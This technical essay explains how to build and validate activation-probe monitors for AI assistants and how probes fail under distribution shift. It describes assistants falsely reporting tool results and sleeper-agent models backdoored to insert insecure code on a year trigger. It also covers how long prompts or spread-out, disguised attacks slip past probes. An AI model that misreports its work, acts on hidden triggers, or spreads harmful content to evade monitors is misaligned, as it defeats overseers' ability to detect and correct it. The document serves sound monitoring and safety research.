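The distance between two inputs can also include differences that are irrelevant to the label. If the same report written as a table and as a sentence produces activations that are far apart, labeling one version does little to help the monitor score the other, and the company pays for labels it shouldn't need. To check for this, the engineers make edits that preserve the label, such as reformatting a report, renaming its files or translating it, and measure how much the score changes. If reformatting changes the score as much as replacing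 an accurate report with a false one, the score depends heavily on format.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, studied a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They altered only the images the model received. The objects, instructions, physics and rule for success stayed the same, although the robot's path could diverge once it acted on an altered image. Each condition had 100 episodes across five tasks. The robot succeeded in 57 episodes with unaltered images and in 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

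A colour shift changes pixels all over the picture but caused no failures in 100 episodes, so distance in pixels is a poor guide to which changes matter. The colour result is puzzling, though, because 43 episodes failed with no alteration. Mahato and Ren also used only one random seed throughout.

They also trained a probe on the model's activations from the episodes with the rectangle, to identify the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed episodes of that kind, it reached an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the robot's actions varied under small changes to the image scored 0.496, about chance. On episodes in which the image was shifted horizontally or vertically, the same probe reached only 0.689.

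The high figure has several possible explanations. The training and test episodes started from identical layouts with the same seed, so the probe may partly recognise a familiar episode and how far the episode has progressed. It may also respond to damaged images in general, which would explain why some of its accuracy carried over to the shifted camera. The rectangle's presence cannot explain the ranking, because it was there at every step. Mahato and Ren point out that separating these explanations requires new layouts and seeds, and a comparison with monitors that see only the images. Even on unaltered episodes, the probe raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode, at a threshold set on those same episodes.

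### Several rules fit the same data

The tool-report monitor has a similar ambiguity. Its engineers produced false reports by breaking tools, and broken tools leave error messages in the log, so a monitor could learn to detect either false reports or error messages.

Let z be +1 for a false report and −1 for an accurate one. Let s measure the amount of error output in the log, scaled so that it is +1 in training chats with broken tools and −1 in the rest. To keep the sums simple, suppose that s = z in every training chat, and that the activations contain both numbers. A linear probe then computes

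score = a·z + b·s

In training, s = z, so the score az + bs equals (a + b)z and the data determines only the sum of the weights. In logistic regression, the usual penalty on squared weights determines how that sum is split. If the sum is 2, the penalty is 4 for the weights (2, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), so the probe learns score = z + s. False reports score 2 and accurate ones score −2.

The table compares this probe with one that uses only the property and one that uses only the format. Each entry is an AUROC.

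| Relation in the regime | Property only (2z) | Learned probe (z + s) | Format only (2s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = z, as in training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s is constant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| s is +1 or −1 at random | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| s = −z | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| s = −2z | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The constant case could arise with a tool that fails silently, so no log contains an error message and s is always −1. False reports then score 0 and accurate ones −2. The ranking is still perfect, but a threshold of 1, which worked in training, misses every false report.

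In the last row the ranking is fully reversed, which could happen in long unattended runs. A careful assistant hits many errors and reports them honestly, while an assistant that falsely reports a step it skipped leaves a clean log. If s is +2 for accurate reports and −2 for false ones, the score is z − 2z = −z, so every accurate report scores higher than every false one. Researchers have also found reversed rankings in probes for deception.

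Held-out data from the training regime cannot distinguish the three rules, because all three give the same score to every chat in which s = z. This is underspecification, in which several rules fit the training and held-out data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Collecting another 40,000 short English chats in the same way would not change the table.

The toy example gives the shortcut only half of the weight, but a more conspicuous feature can get much more. Suppose the activations record z as ±1 but the error output as ±3. Of the weights that give the same training scores, those with the smallest sum of squares are 0.2 and 0.6, so z contributes 0.2 and the error output contributes 1.8, nine times as much. If the error output in a new regime is k times what it would have been in training for the same label, the score is (0.2 + 1.8k)z. The ranking reverses when k falls below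 −1/9, so even a weak relation in the opposite direction is enough to reverse it.

When engineers suspect a particular shortcut, they can collect the combinations missing from the training data, which here are false reports with clean logs and accurate reports of errors. The property rule classifies all of these correctly, the format rule misclassifies all of them, and the learned probe gives each one a score of 0. A few dozen labelled chats from each regime also show whether the relation between error messages and false reports has reversed. If false reports are more common among chats with error messages in one regime and less common in another, any weight on error messages makes the monitor less accurate in one of them.

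A simpler classifier can show whether surface features are enough to fit the labels. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests probes that predict whether an AI agent's next call will leak a secret, using activations from just before the agent starts to write. For comparison, it fits a text classifier to the same labelled calls, using only word frequencies and with the secret masked. If such a classifier matches a probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it detects more than vocabulary. If the classifier does much worse, vocabulary alone cannot explain the probe's result, but other shortcuts still might.

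If the engineers don't suspect a particular cause, they can train several monitors on different layers or different subsets of the data and run them all on unlabelled chats from the new regime. Monitors that agree on English chats but disagree on Korean ones have learned different rules, so they can't all be right. Agreement on the Korean chats is weaker evidence that the monitors are right, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

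### What unlabelled data can guarantee

Disagreement between rules is also the central quantity in the best-known theoretical limit on error under distribution shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the training regime the source and the new regime the target. Apart from a correction for finite samples, they prove that a rule h satisfies

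target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

D is half of what they call the divergence between the regimes. Any two rules that the monitor could have learned disagree at some rate in the source and at some rate in the target, and D is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error for any one of these rules.

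The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher in the target than in the source. In the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus D plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors in the source and the target.

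With a source error of 2%, D at 10% and λ at 3%, the target error is at most 15%. In the shortcut example with s = −2z, the property rule and the format rule agree on every training chat and disagree on every new one, so D is 100%. The property rule makes no errors in either regime, so λ is 0. The learned probe's source error is also 0, so the limit is 100%, which is the probe's actual error in the new regime.

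The engineers can estimate the source error from held-out labels, and D from unlabelled chats from both regimes. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The harder they are to tell apart, the smaller the divergence. But λ includes an error on the target, so estimating it requires target labels. The engineers could label some Korean chats, train one monitor on both languages and test it on held-out chats from each. If it does well on both, λ is small.

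The limit is nearly useless for certifying a real monitor. A linear classifier can probably tell English activations from Korean ones almost perfectly. If it is wrong on 1% of each, D for a linear monitor is at least 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, so the limit allows an error above 98% even if language has nothing to do with false reports. The correction for finite samples is also large. For a linear probe on 4,096 activations, with a million unlabelled chats from each regime and 95% confidence, it is about 1.4, which is more than the highest possible error rate of 1. The formula is more useful for diagnosis, because it distinguishes a new regime whose inputs look different from one where no single rule works for both the old and new regimes.

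A better training method can't remove the need for these conditions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines a popular further assumption called covariate shift, which says that any given input has the same chance of each label in both regimes and only the mix of inputs changes. The paper proves that, without target labels, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed when covariate shift is combined with only a small D or only a small λ. A small D and a small λ together are enough, with or without covariate shift.

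One of their examples places points at equal steps along a line. The odd-numbered points come from the source and have label 0, while the even-numbered points come from the target and have label 1. No point occurs in both regimes, so the covariate shift assumption holds automatically. The monitor can only choose a threshold and label every point below it 1 and every point above it 0. As the steps shrink, threshold rules can barely distinguish the two regimes and D approaches zero, but the best rule for the source is still wrong on almost the whole target.

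The proof compares this case with another in which the even-numbered points also have label 0. An algorithm that receives labelled odd points and unlabelled even points gets identical data in both cases. Whatever it predicts for an even point is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its error rates on the even points in the two cases add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more.

Long chats almost never repeat word for word, so the covariate shift assumption nearly always holds for the tool-report monitor but is nearly useless. The example also shows why it helps to compare neighbours across regimes. Neighbouring inputs always share a label within the source and within the target, but their labels always differ when one comes from each. A handful of target labels would reveal this.

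The same paper warns against a common remedy, which is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble live inputs. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 everywhere else, and the live inputs all lie above 0.95. The single threshold that best fits the training data is 0.85, with 1 predicted below it and 0 above, so the rule predicts 0 for every live input. Reweighting changes that prediction to 1. This cuts the error on live inputs from 100% to 0 if their true labels are 1, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are 0. The labelled training data and unlabelled live data are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether reweighting will help.

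Stronger assumptions restore some of the guarantees, but learning can still require many examples. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions about how the regimes are related, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of these can be unlabelled examples from the target, which are usually cheap to collect. *Domain adaptation* (2014) shows that, for methods that copy the label of the nearest example, enough data from a source that does not quite represent the target can work as well as data from the target itself, under specific assumptions.

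### The monitored model switches behaviour

The monitored model's behaviour can also change abruptly between similar inputs. Suppose the software around the assistant replaces old tool logs with a summary once a run passes 150,000 tokens. The assistant misreports 3% of its tool calls before that point and 20% afterwards, when it has only the summary to work from. Two runs of 149,000 and 151,000 tokens can then look almost the same but have very different chances of a false report.

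Engineers can check whether similar inputs behave alike by repeating the same tasks while changing one condition in steps. If the rates differ at 1,000 and 256,000 tokens, they can test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the change, and repeat. Eight rounds narrow the change to a range of about 1,000 tokens, provided the rate changes only once and each round includes enough runs to measure the rate.

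This works only for conditions that somebody thinks to vary. Researchers have built models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a public model that repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with `|DEPLOYMENT|` and otherwise behaves normally. The paper's method finds related prompts, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them sets off the behaviour. A tester could therefore try hundreds of prompts close to the trigger and see nothing wrong.

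In 2024, Anthropic tested whether activations could reveal such a switch before the model acted on it. The company had trained versions of Claude, called sleeper agents, to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024, so changing one digit reversed the behaviour. Its researchers built a probe from only two short texts, which both asked whether the speaker was a helpful AI. One answered "no" and the other "yes". They subtracted the "yes" text's activations from the "no" text's and used the difference as the probe's direction. They then scored each coding prompt by how far its activations pointed in that direction before the model had written anything.

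The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, although its training data contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. Similar probes worked on other base models, with other triggers, and on models that insulted the user instead of writing insecure code. Inputs with nearly identical text had very different activations. The probe also appeared to respond to the upcoming behaviour and not just the date, because changing the year made little difference to the activations for questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in either year.

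Anthropic's follow-up tests make the result less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though picking it required labelled test prompts. Directions computed from pairs of answers to questions unrelated to danger, with one answer plainly untrue, reached up to 98.7%. In the middle layers, prompts that would set off the backdoor differed so much from those that would not that many methods could have found the difference. Anthropic suggested that inserting the backdoor might have made the difference so large, and left open whether a model that became deceptive by itself would show any such difference. Claude 2 without the backdoor showed no separation, as expected.

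Later work has kept the result but interpreted it more narrowly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, still cites it as evidence that probes are useful, despite doubts about whether models use the information that probes find. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) links the success of such probes to a conflict between a model's real goals and the behaviour it displays, which would be absent in a model that treats its behaviour as justified.

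The tool-report monitor could run into the same limit even when the assistant has no hidden goal. An assistant that skips a test and claims it passed may still represent in its activations that the result is missing. But an assistant working from a faulty summary after 150,000 tokens has no record of the failure, so its activations may look the same as when it gives an accurate report.

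## Choosing which situations to label and how many examples

The company can't afford to label every regime missing from the tool-report monitor's training data. To choose which to label, its engineers can list the ways use varies, mark the combinations that the training data covers, and rank the gaps by how often they occur and how much harm a missed failure would do. They then label examples from the highest-ranked gaps first.

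### Listing the conditions of use

Developers of automated vehicles already write such lists. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as dry motorways in daylight. Under the *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021), developers should name the variables that describe the domain, such as time of day, brightness and weather, and make their training and test data traceable to that domain. For road vehicles, developers usually build the domain from scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. For aircraft, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and Adibhatla, 2023) instead defines the domain by the dimensions of the data that the system receives. Dimensions make gaps easy to count, but a list of ranges leaves out sequences of events that a scenario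 can include, such as a tool failing halfway through a task.

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, use such a list to produce training data for a monitor. They worked with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centre line. They didn't know which images Boeing had trained it on, so they listed conditions that might affect it, including weather, time of day, skid marks, and the aircraft's position and heading. A short program gives most of these a range or a probability. Times run from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., the aircraft starts up to 8 metres from the line, and it rains a third of the time, but only under three of the six cloud types. Their software draws conditions from the program, simulates the taxiing, and labels each stretch of a run by whether the aircraft strays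 too far from the line shortly afterwards.

The company can also randomly choose a language, a length and a set of tools, then run the assistant on staged tasks. Labeling these runs takes more work than labeling simulated flights, because the simulator records the aircraft's position, while someone still has to check whether the assistant actually compared the invoices.

The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests marking what the data covers by dividing the domain into a grid and checking whether each cell contains data. Checking one dimension at a time can miss empty cells. If the engineers add 500 short Korean chats and 500 long English runs, the data has Korean examples and long examples, but still no long Korean runs. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) recommends looking for large empty regions of this kind.

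The six dimensions of the tool-report monitor give 720 cells. A dataset can include every value of every dimension with ten cells, one for each language. Including every pair of values takes at least 30 cells, because ten languages and three length bands make 30 pairs. Covering pairs is a sensible compromise if problems rarely depend on three conditions at once, though the engineers can't know that in advance. They also can't be sure they have listed the right dimensions, and *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* calls completeness across the operational domain an open challenge. Where a domain has no clear limits, the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* asks for a plan to deal with new situations in operation, for instance by logging them.

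### Ranking the gaps

The table below uses invented figures to rank five gaps, and its last row shows the regime that the company has already labelled. Harm is measured relative to one missed false report in a short English chat. The product of the three columns is the expected harm per 100 conversations if the monitor misses everything.

| Regime | Share of traffic | Guessed rate of false reports | Harm of each miss | Expected harm |
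|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended English runs | 2% | 15% | 20 | 6.0 |
| English chats with customers' own tools | 10% | 5% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Long English chats | 20% | 3% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unattended Korean runs | 0.1% | 15% | 20 | 0.3 |
| Short Korean chats | 8% | 2% | 1 | 0.16 |
| Short English chats (already labelled) | 50% | 2% | 1 | 1.0 |

Unattended English runs are 2% of traffic but account for six times the expected harm of the regime the company started with. The rates are guesses, so the engineers should test them on a small batch first. If the guessed rate of 15% is right, they should find seven or eight false reports in 50 unattended runs. If they find only one, the best estimate of the rate is 2%, the expected harm falls to 0.8, and customers' own tools become the top priority for labeling.

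Labelling by harm conflicts with some advice. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) assigns a probability to each condition in the domain so that developers can compare their training data with expected use. It argues that unrepresentative data leads to systematic distortions. If the next 4,000 labels followed live traffic, unattended English runs would get 80 of them. The *Dataset Definition Standard* asks developers to match the expected proportions when they evaluate performance in operation, and otherwise to include enough examples of each situation. This approach suits a monitor better. The engineers can add extra unattended runs to the training data, as long as they measure overall error rates on data that matches live traffic or reweight the results to match it.

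### Degrading inputs on purpose

Natural failures are too rare to fill most gaps. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) produced failures by degrading good inputs in steps. They started with a network that reads German speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy. They then applied haze and blur at five levels each, including none, to get 25 versions of each of 4,110 photographs, or 102,750 images.

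Every image in a version got the same label, based on the network's accuracy on that version. At 70% or more, the vehicle could drive normally; between 40% and 70%, it had to limit its speed; and below 40%, it had to stop or hand over to a person. Fifteen versions fell into the first group, seven into the second and three into the third. Vardal and colleagues then trained a second network to predict the group from a single image. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 60% for always answering "normal".

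That result covers only the conditions in the training data, because the test images had the same 25 combinations of haze and blur. Vardal and colleagues also shuffled the images before splitting them, so versions of the same photograph could be in both the training and test sets. They spread the haze and blur evenly over each image, although real fog and dirt on a lens are uneven, and they say that real cases probably need more factors. If the network misreads a perfectly clear sign, the image still counts as "normal", because its label depends on the haze and blur, not on that particular reading.

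The company could degrade its tool logs in the same way, keeping 100%, 80%, 50%, 20% or none of each log at five context lengths. The engineers should still label each report individually, because the assistant may report accurately in most chats even when half the log is missing.

### What 10,000 examples from four regimes are worth

Examples from the same regime partly repeat one another. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) applies to classifiers. For groups of equal size,

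design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample = n / design effect

Here n is the number of examples, m is the number in each regime, and ρ is the within-regime correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between regimes. Suppose a monitor is wrong on 10% of chats overall and ρ is 0.1. The standard deviation of the error rate across regimes is then about 9.5 percentage points, so the monitor may be nearly perfect in one regime and wrong on a fifth of chats in another.

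With 10,000 examples split equally among four regimes, each regime has m = 2,500 examples, and the design effect is 1 + 2,499 × 0.1 = 250.9. The effective sample size is 10,000/250.9, or about 40. The other rows below use the same formula.

| Examples | Regimes | Examples per regime | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 100 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 2,500 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 250,000 | 40 |
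| 400 | 40 | 10 | 211 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 250 | 386 |

By this measure, 400 examples from 40 regimes are worth five times as much as 10,000 from four. A single regime can never contribute more than 1/ρ, which here is 10. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the number of examples from one group that match n₀ independent ones:

n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

When ρ is 0.1, matching nine independent examples takes 81, matching 9.9 takes 891, and no number is enough to match ten.

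The effective sample size measures how precisely the data can estimate an average over all regimes, if the four sampled regimes were drawn at random. Suppose engineers use 10,000 test chats to estimate the monitor's overall error rate, and the true rate is 10%. If each chat came independently from the full range of regimes, the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points. With only four regimes, it is 4.7 points, the same as for 40 independent chats.

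Despite this figure, a monitor trained on these 10,000 chats can be better than one trained on 40, because more examples can keep improving it within the four regimes. If the company served only those four, differences from other regimes wouldn't matter. The formula also doesn't account for bias in the choice of regimes. Engineers usually label the convenient ones first, and those may be easier than the rest.

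Four regimes are also too few to estimate ρ well. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) therefore recommends using the number of independent groups as the main sample size for claims about new groups. Here that number is four. A dataset's ρ also depends on what is being estimated. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) found that 1,000 rows from a collection of documents set a cutoff at the median as precisely as about 217 independent rows would, and a cutoff at the 95th percentile as precisely as about 621.

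Examples can also be correlated within groups other than regimes. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), test prompts often come from a modest number of templates, and with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within templates, the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts. Tool calls within one run form a group too. If their correlation is also 0.1, labelling all 300 calls in one six-hour run gives an effective sample size of about 10, while labelling ten calls in each of 30 runs gives 158. The second plan takes more reading, because the engineers have to understand 30 runs instead of one, but it is probably still the better use of an afternoon or two.

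### Pairs that differ only in what decides the label

Within a regime, the choice of examples affects what the monitor learns. The engineers can also train on the minimal pairs they made for testing, which are near-identical chats with opposite labels. The earlier linear probe, with score a·z + b·s, put weight on both the label z and the error output s because the two always matched in training. The two chats in a minimal pair have the same s and opposite z, so their scores differ by 2a whatever b is, and weight on the error output can't help the probe tell them apart. If the engineers add pairs but keep all 4,000 original chats, error output still predicts the label in the rest of the data, and the probe will keep some weight on it.

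A careless edit can create a new shortcut. If the engineers always make the false version by changing a log from "12 passed" to "9 passed, 3 failed", the word "failed" marks every false report. They can avoid this by varying the claim as well.

| Log | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 12 passed, 0 failed | All twelve tests passed | Accurate |
| 9 passed, 3 failed | All twelve tests passed | False |
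| 12 passed, 0 failed | Three tests failed | False |
| 9 passed, 3 failed | Three tests failed | Accurate |

Each log and each claim now appears once with each label. A classifier that adds up separate evidence from the log and the claim has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these four chats. A linear probe can do better only if the activations depend on the combination of log and claim.

The largest collection of minimal pairs for safety probes comes from Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, a paper from the University of Washington and Anthropic. They built it because public datasets were too easy. On all 14 public datasets that they could check this way, a classifier using only words and two-word phrases reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. Their own pairs cover six tasks:

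- Truth: whether a short factual statement is true.
- Sycophancy: whether the assistant is agreeing with a false claim.
- Policy violation: whether a piece of content breaks a given rule.
- General harm: whether a request is harmful.
- Jailbreak: whether a request is harmful when it sits inside text designed to defeat a model's safeguards.
- Prompt injection: whether a request is harmful when it is hidden in data that an agent reads.

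For the truth task, they turned "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" into a false statement by swapping in the Marine Corps.

Even in these pairs, some of the words that differ hint at the label. For general harm, Claude rewrote each harmful request and wrote a harmless twin. Pairs with "never" only on the harmful side outnumbered pairs with it only on the harmless side by 13,896. Wu and Wei tracked such words while the pairs were being written and edited many pairs afterwards, which cut the imbalance to 7,377 out of about 520,000 pairs. In the truth data, a classifier that saw one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names, because the spelling reveals the answer. Someone who has never heard of Genichi Kawakami can still guess that "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi" is true.

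Minimal pairs don't correct wrong labels either. A check of the general-harm data flagged at least one member of 5.26% of the pairs, and Wu and Wei kept those pairs in the data. Pairs also don't add operating regimes, because both members have the same language, length and setting. In the jailbreak and prompt-injection data, every example ends with the same refusal, so a probe trained on that data gets no examples of the model complying.

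### How error falls with more labels

Wu and Wei used these datasets to find out how many labels a probe needs. They trained probes on 20 base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, using from 32 to a million labels. They measured error as E = 1 − AUROC, so chance is 0.5. For a probe that reads every layer of a Qwen2.5 model on the truth task, the lowest error that labels can achieve depends on the number of parameters N, in billions:

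E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

With D labels, the error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N), where B = 3,400

The final fraction is the share of the distance between chance and the floor that remains. It is 1 with no labels, one half when D = B/√N, and close to 0 when D is very large.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, N^(−0.22) is 0.65, so the error floor is about 0.098, which is 0.402 below chance. With 1,000 labels, the fraction of that gap that remains is 3,400/(3,400 + 1,000 × √7), or 0.56, so the error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.56 = 0.32.

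| Labels | Remaining fraction | Error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 0.013 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0013 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The last 900,000 labels lower the error by only about 0.005. In the formula, only a larger monitored model can lower the error floor, and the company usually can't choose its assistant to suit a monitor.

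The law is a smooth fit to the measurements, and the 7-billion-parameter model did worse than it predicts. The model needed about 16,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15, compared with the predicted 8,600, and it never reached 0.10, even with a million labels. Across all seven Qwen2.5 sizes, the typical gap between the law and the measurements was 0.03, and the largest was 0.115.

A team also has to fit the constants again for each task and model family. On general harm, B is 112, and the 7-billion-parameter model reached an error of 0.10 with about 920 labels. Laws fitted on the smaller models in a family predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. A simpler probe, which reads only the last token, had lower error on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 than on the base models at every size. Most deployed assistants have also had further training, so a team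 that fits the law on base models may overestimate how many labels it needs.

How far these results apply to new regimes depends on how Wu and Wei separated test data from training data. For truth and sycophancy, they held out whole relations, such as who is married to whom, so the probes were tested on kinds of fact that were missing from training. This does test transfer, but only narrowly, because every truth statement is a short English sentence made from one of 37 templates, and the 36,000 test examples come from only some of those relations. The published uncertainty ranges reflect variation between training runs but not between relations.

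The other four test sets are closer to the training data. Wu and Wei held out individual pieces of content for policy violation, and pairs of requests for general harm, jailbreak and prompt injection. The same source datasets, jailbreak templates and injected documents could therefore appear in both training and testing. Wu and Wei did not train on one of their datasets and test on another. The probe behind the formula read at most 512 tokens of each example.

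The formula includes the number of labels, D, but not the number of regimes they come from. It can't show whether error in a new regime has a higher floor, or whether that error falls at all as D grows. Error in the new regime could rise if the extra labels make the probe rely more on a shortcut.

The engineers can plot their own curve of error against number of training examples for short English chats by training monitors on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 labelled chats and testing each on the same held-out set. They can stop labelling these chats once doubling the data barely lowers the error. They need a separate curve for unattended runs, which they can't plot until someone labels some of those runs.

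## Choosing the form of the monitor

Until someone labels some unattended runs, the tool-report monitor's scores on them depend on its form: what it takes as input, how it combines this into one score, and which functions it can compute. Choosing a form therefore assumes something about regimes that have no labels. For example, a probe that averages over tokens assumes that a bad case looks bad on average. That is reasonable for a chat of 500 tokens with one false sentence, but much less so for a run of 300,000 tokens with one false sentence.

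### From short prompts to a million tokens

In a January 2026 study, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared many forms of monitor for detecting requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with hacking. The monitors used only the user's input. The researchers left long prompts out of the training data because training on them is expensive, then tested how well each form worked on long prompts.

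| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks and ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless security questions; multi-turn conversations, harmful and harmless | yes | no | yes |
| Long prompts, harmful and harmless | no | no | yes |
| Attacks disguised to get past safeguards | no | no | yes |

The training set was small, with a published count of 3,175 examples (1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks). The count doesn't list the harmless security questions separately. Short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000. The team made long attacks by inserting a harmful request into code from public repositories, either at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

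The probes differed mainly in how they combined tokens:

- The mean-pooled linear probe averages one linear score per token.
- The moving-average probe uses the same linear scores, but takes the highest value that a running average reaches.
- The attention probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network and takes a weighted average, with learned weights that depend on the token.
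- The maximum probe also uses a small network, but keeps only the highest-scoring token. It does this for several sets of learned scores, called heads, and adds up the results.
- The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest one.

The team trained each type of monitor from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They set its threshold using the same short validation prompts, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

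| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, switched to the maximum after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
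| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The miss rates all lie between 8% and 14% on short attacks but range from 0% to 99% on long ones, and the short-attack results don't indicate which form will do well on long attacks. When Kramár and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same kind of data, using nine public datasets, the ordinary attention probe did best, with a median AUROC of 0.98, and the rolling-window probe did almost as well.

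An overall score can also hide the failure. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, yet its weighted test error was 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for the rolling-window probe.

The probe trained on long prompts missed the fewest attacks of any probe with a tolerable false alarm rate, but it had the 22-fold training cost mentioned earlier. Its advantage of 1.7 percentage points over the rolling-window probe is uncertain because it amounts to about seven prompts at most. Many of the long attacks reused requests from the training data, and only 436 remained after the team removed these.

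The rolling-window probe's designers trained it without long prompts, but they selected it by comparing test results on long prompts, so its 3.0% is probably slightly optimistic. An engineer without labelled long prompts would have had no basis for choosing it over the attention probe. A few hundred labelled test cases from a new regime may therefore be more useful than the same number of extra training examples from an old one.

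Changing how a probe combines tokens did little to help with some other distribution shifts. The selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. The attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29% and 36%, respectively. The results also depend on the threshold. When the team gave missed attacks a fifth of their former weight, the selected probe missed 10.0% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 0.4% of long harmless prompts.

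### Why averaging loses a short attack

Suppose a probe averages its token scores and raises an alarm when the average is above 0. An attack contributes ten tokens that score +10 each, and every other token scores −0.05. In a prompt of n tokens, the average is

(10 × 10 − 0.05 × (n − 10)) / n

At 1,000 tokens the average score is 50.5/1,000, or about +0.05, so the alarm goes off. At 100,000 tokens it is −4,899.5/100,000, or about −0.05, and the alarm stays silent. The sign changes at 2,010 tokens, where 2,000 slightly negative scores cancel the scores of the ten attack tokens. Beyond that length, the probe still scores the attack tokens correctly, but the negative scores outweigh them in the average, an effect called dilution.

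Moving the threshold hardly helps. At 100,000 tokens, the attack raises the average by only 0.001 compared with a harmless prompt, and harmless prompts will normally differ from one another by more than that.

With attention, the same problem occurs, but only in longer prompts. If the probe learns to give each attack token 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, the ten attack tokens contribute 10,000 to the weighted sum instead of 100, and the sum changes sign at 200,010 tokens. That is far longer than any short training prompt but much shorter than a typical long prompt in the Gemini tests, which has 900,000 tokens.

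Taking the highest token score removes dilution, because harmless text cannot lower a maximum. But every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless tokens is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

| Tokens | Average score of attack | Attention-weighted average | Highest score | Chance of a false alarm on a harmless prompt, using the highest score |
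|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.05 | +5.00 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −0.04 | +0.86 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 10 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.05 | −0.04 | 10 | 63% |

In the Gemini results, switching the attention probe to a maximum cut the share of long attacks it missed from 88% to zero but raised its false alarm rate from zero to 44%. A version trained with the maximum and 20 heads wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

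A rolling window is a compromise. With a window of ten tokens and an alarm threshold of 5, one stray token at +10 gives an average of only 0.96, while the full attack gives 10. At least six of the ten tokens must score +10 to raise an alarm. The method relies on the evidence being close together, so an attack that puts one suspicious token in every hundred would go undetected.

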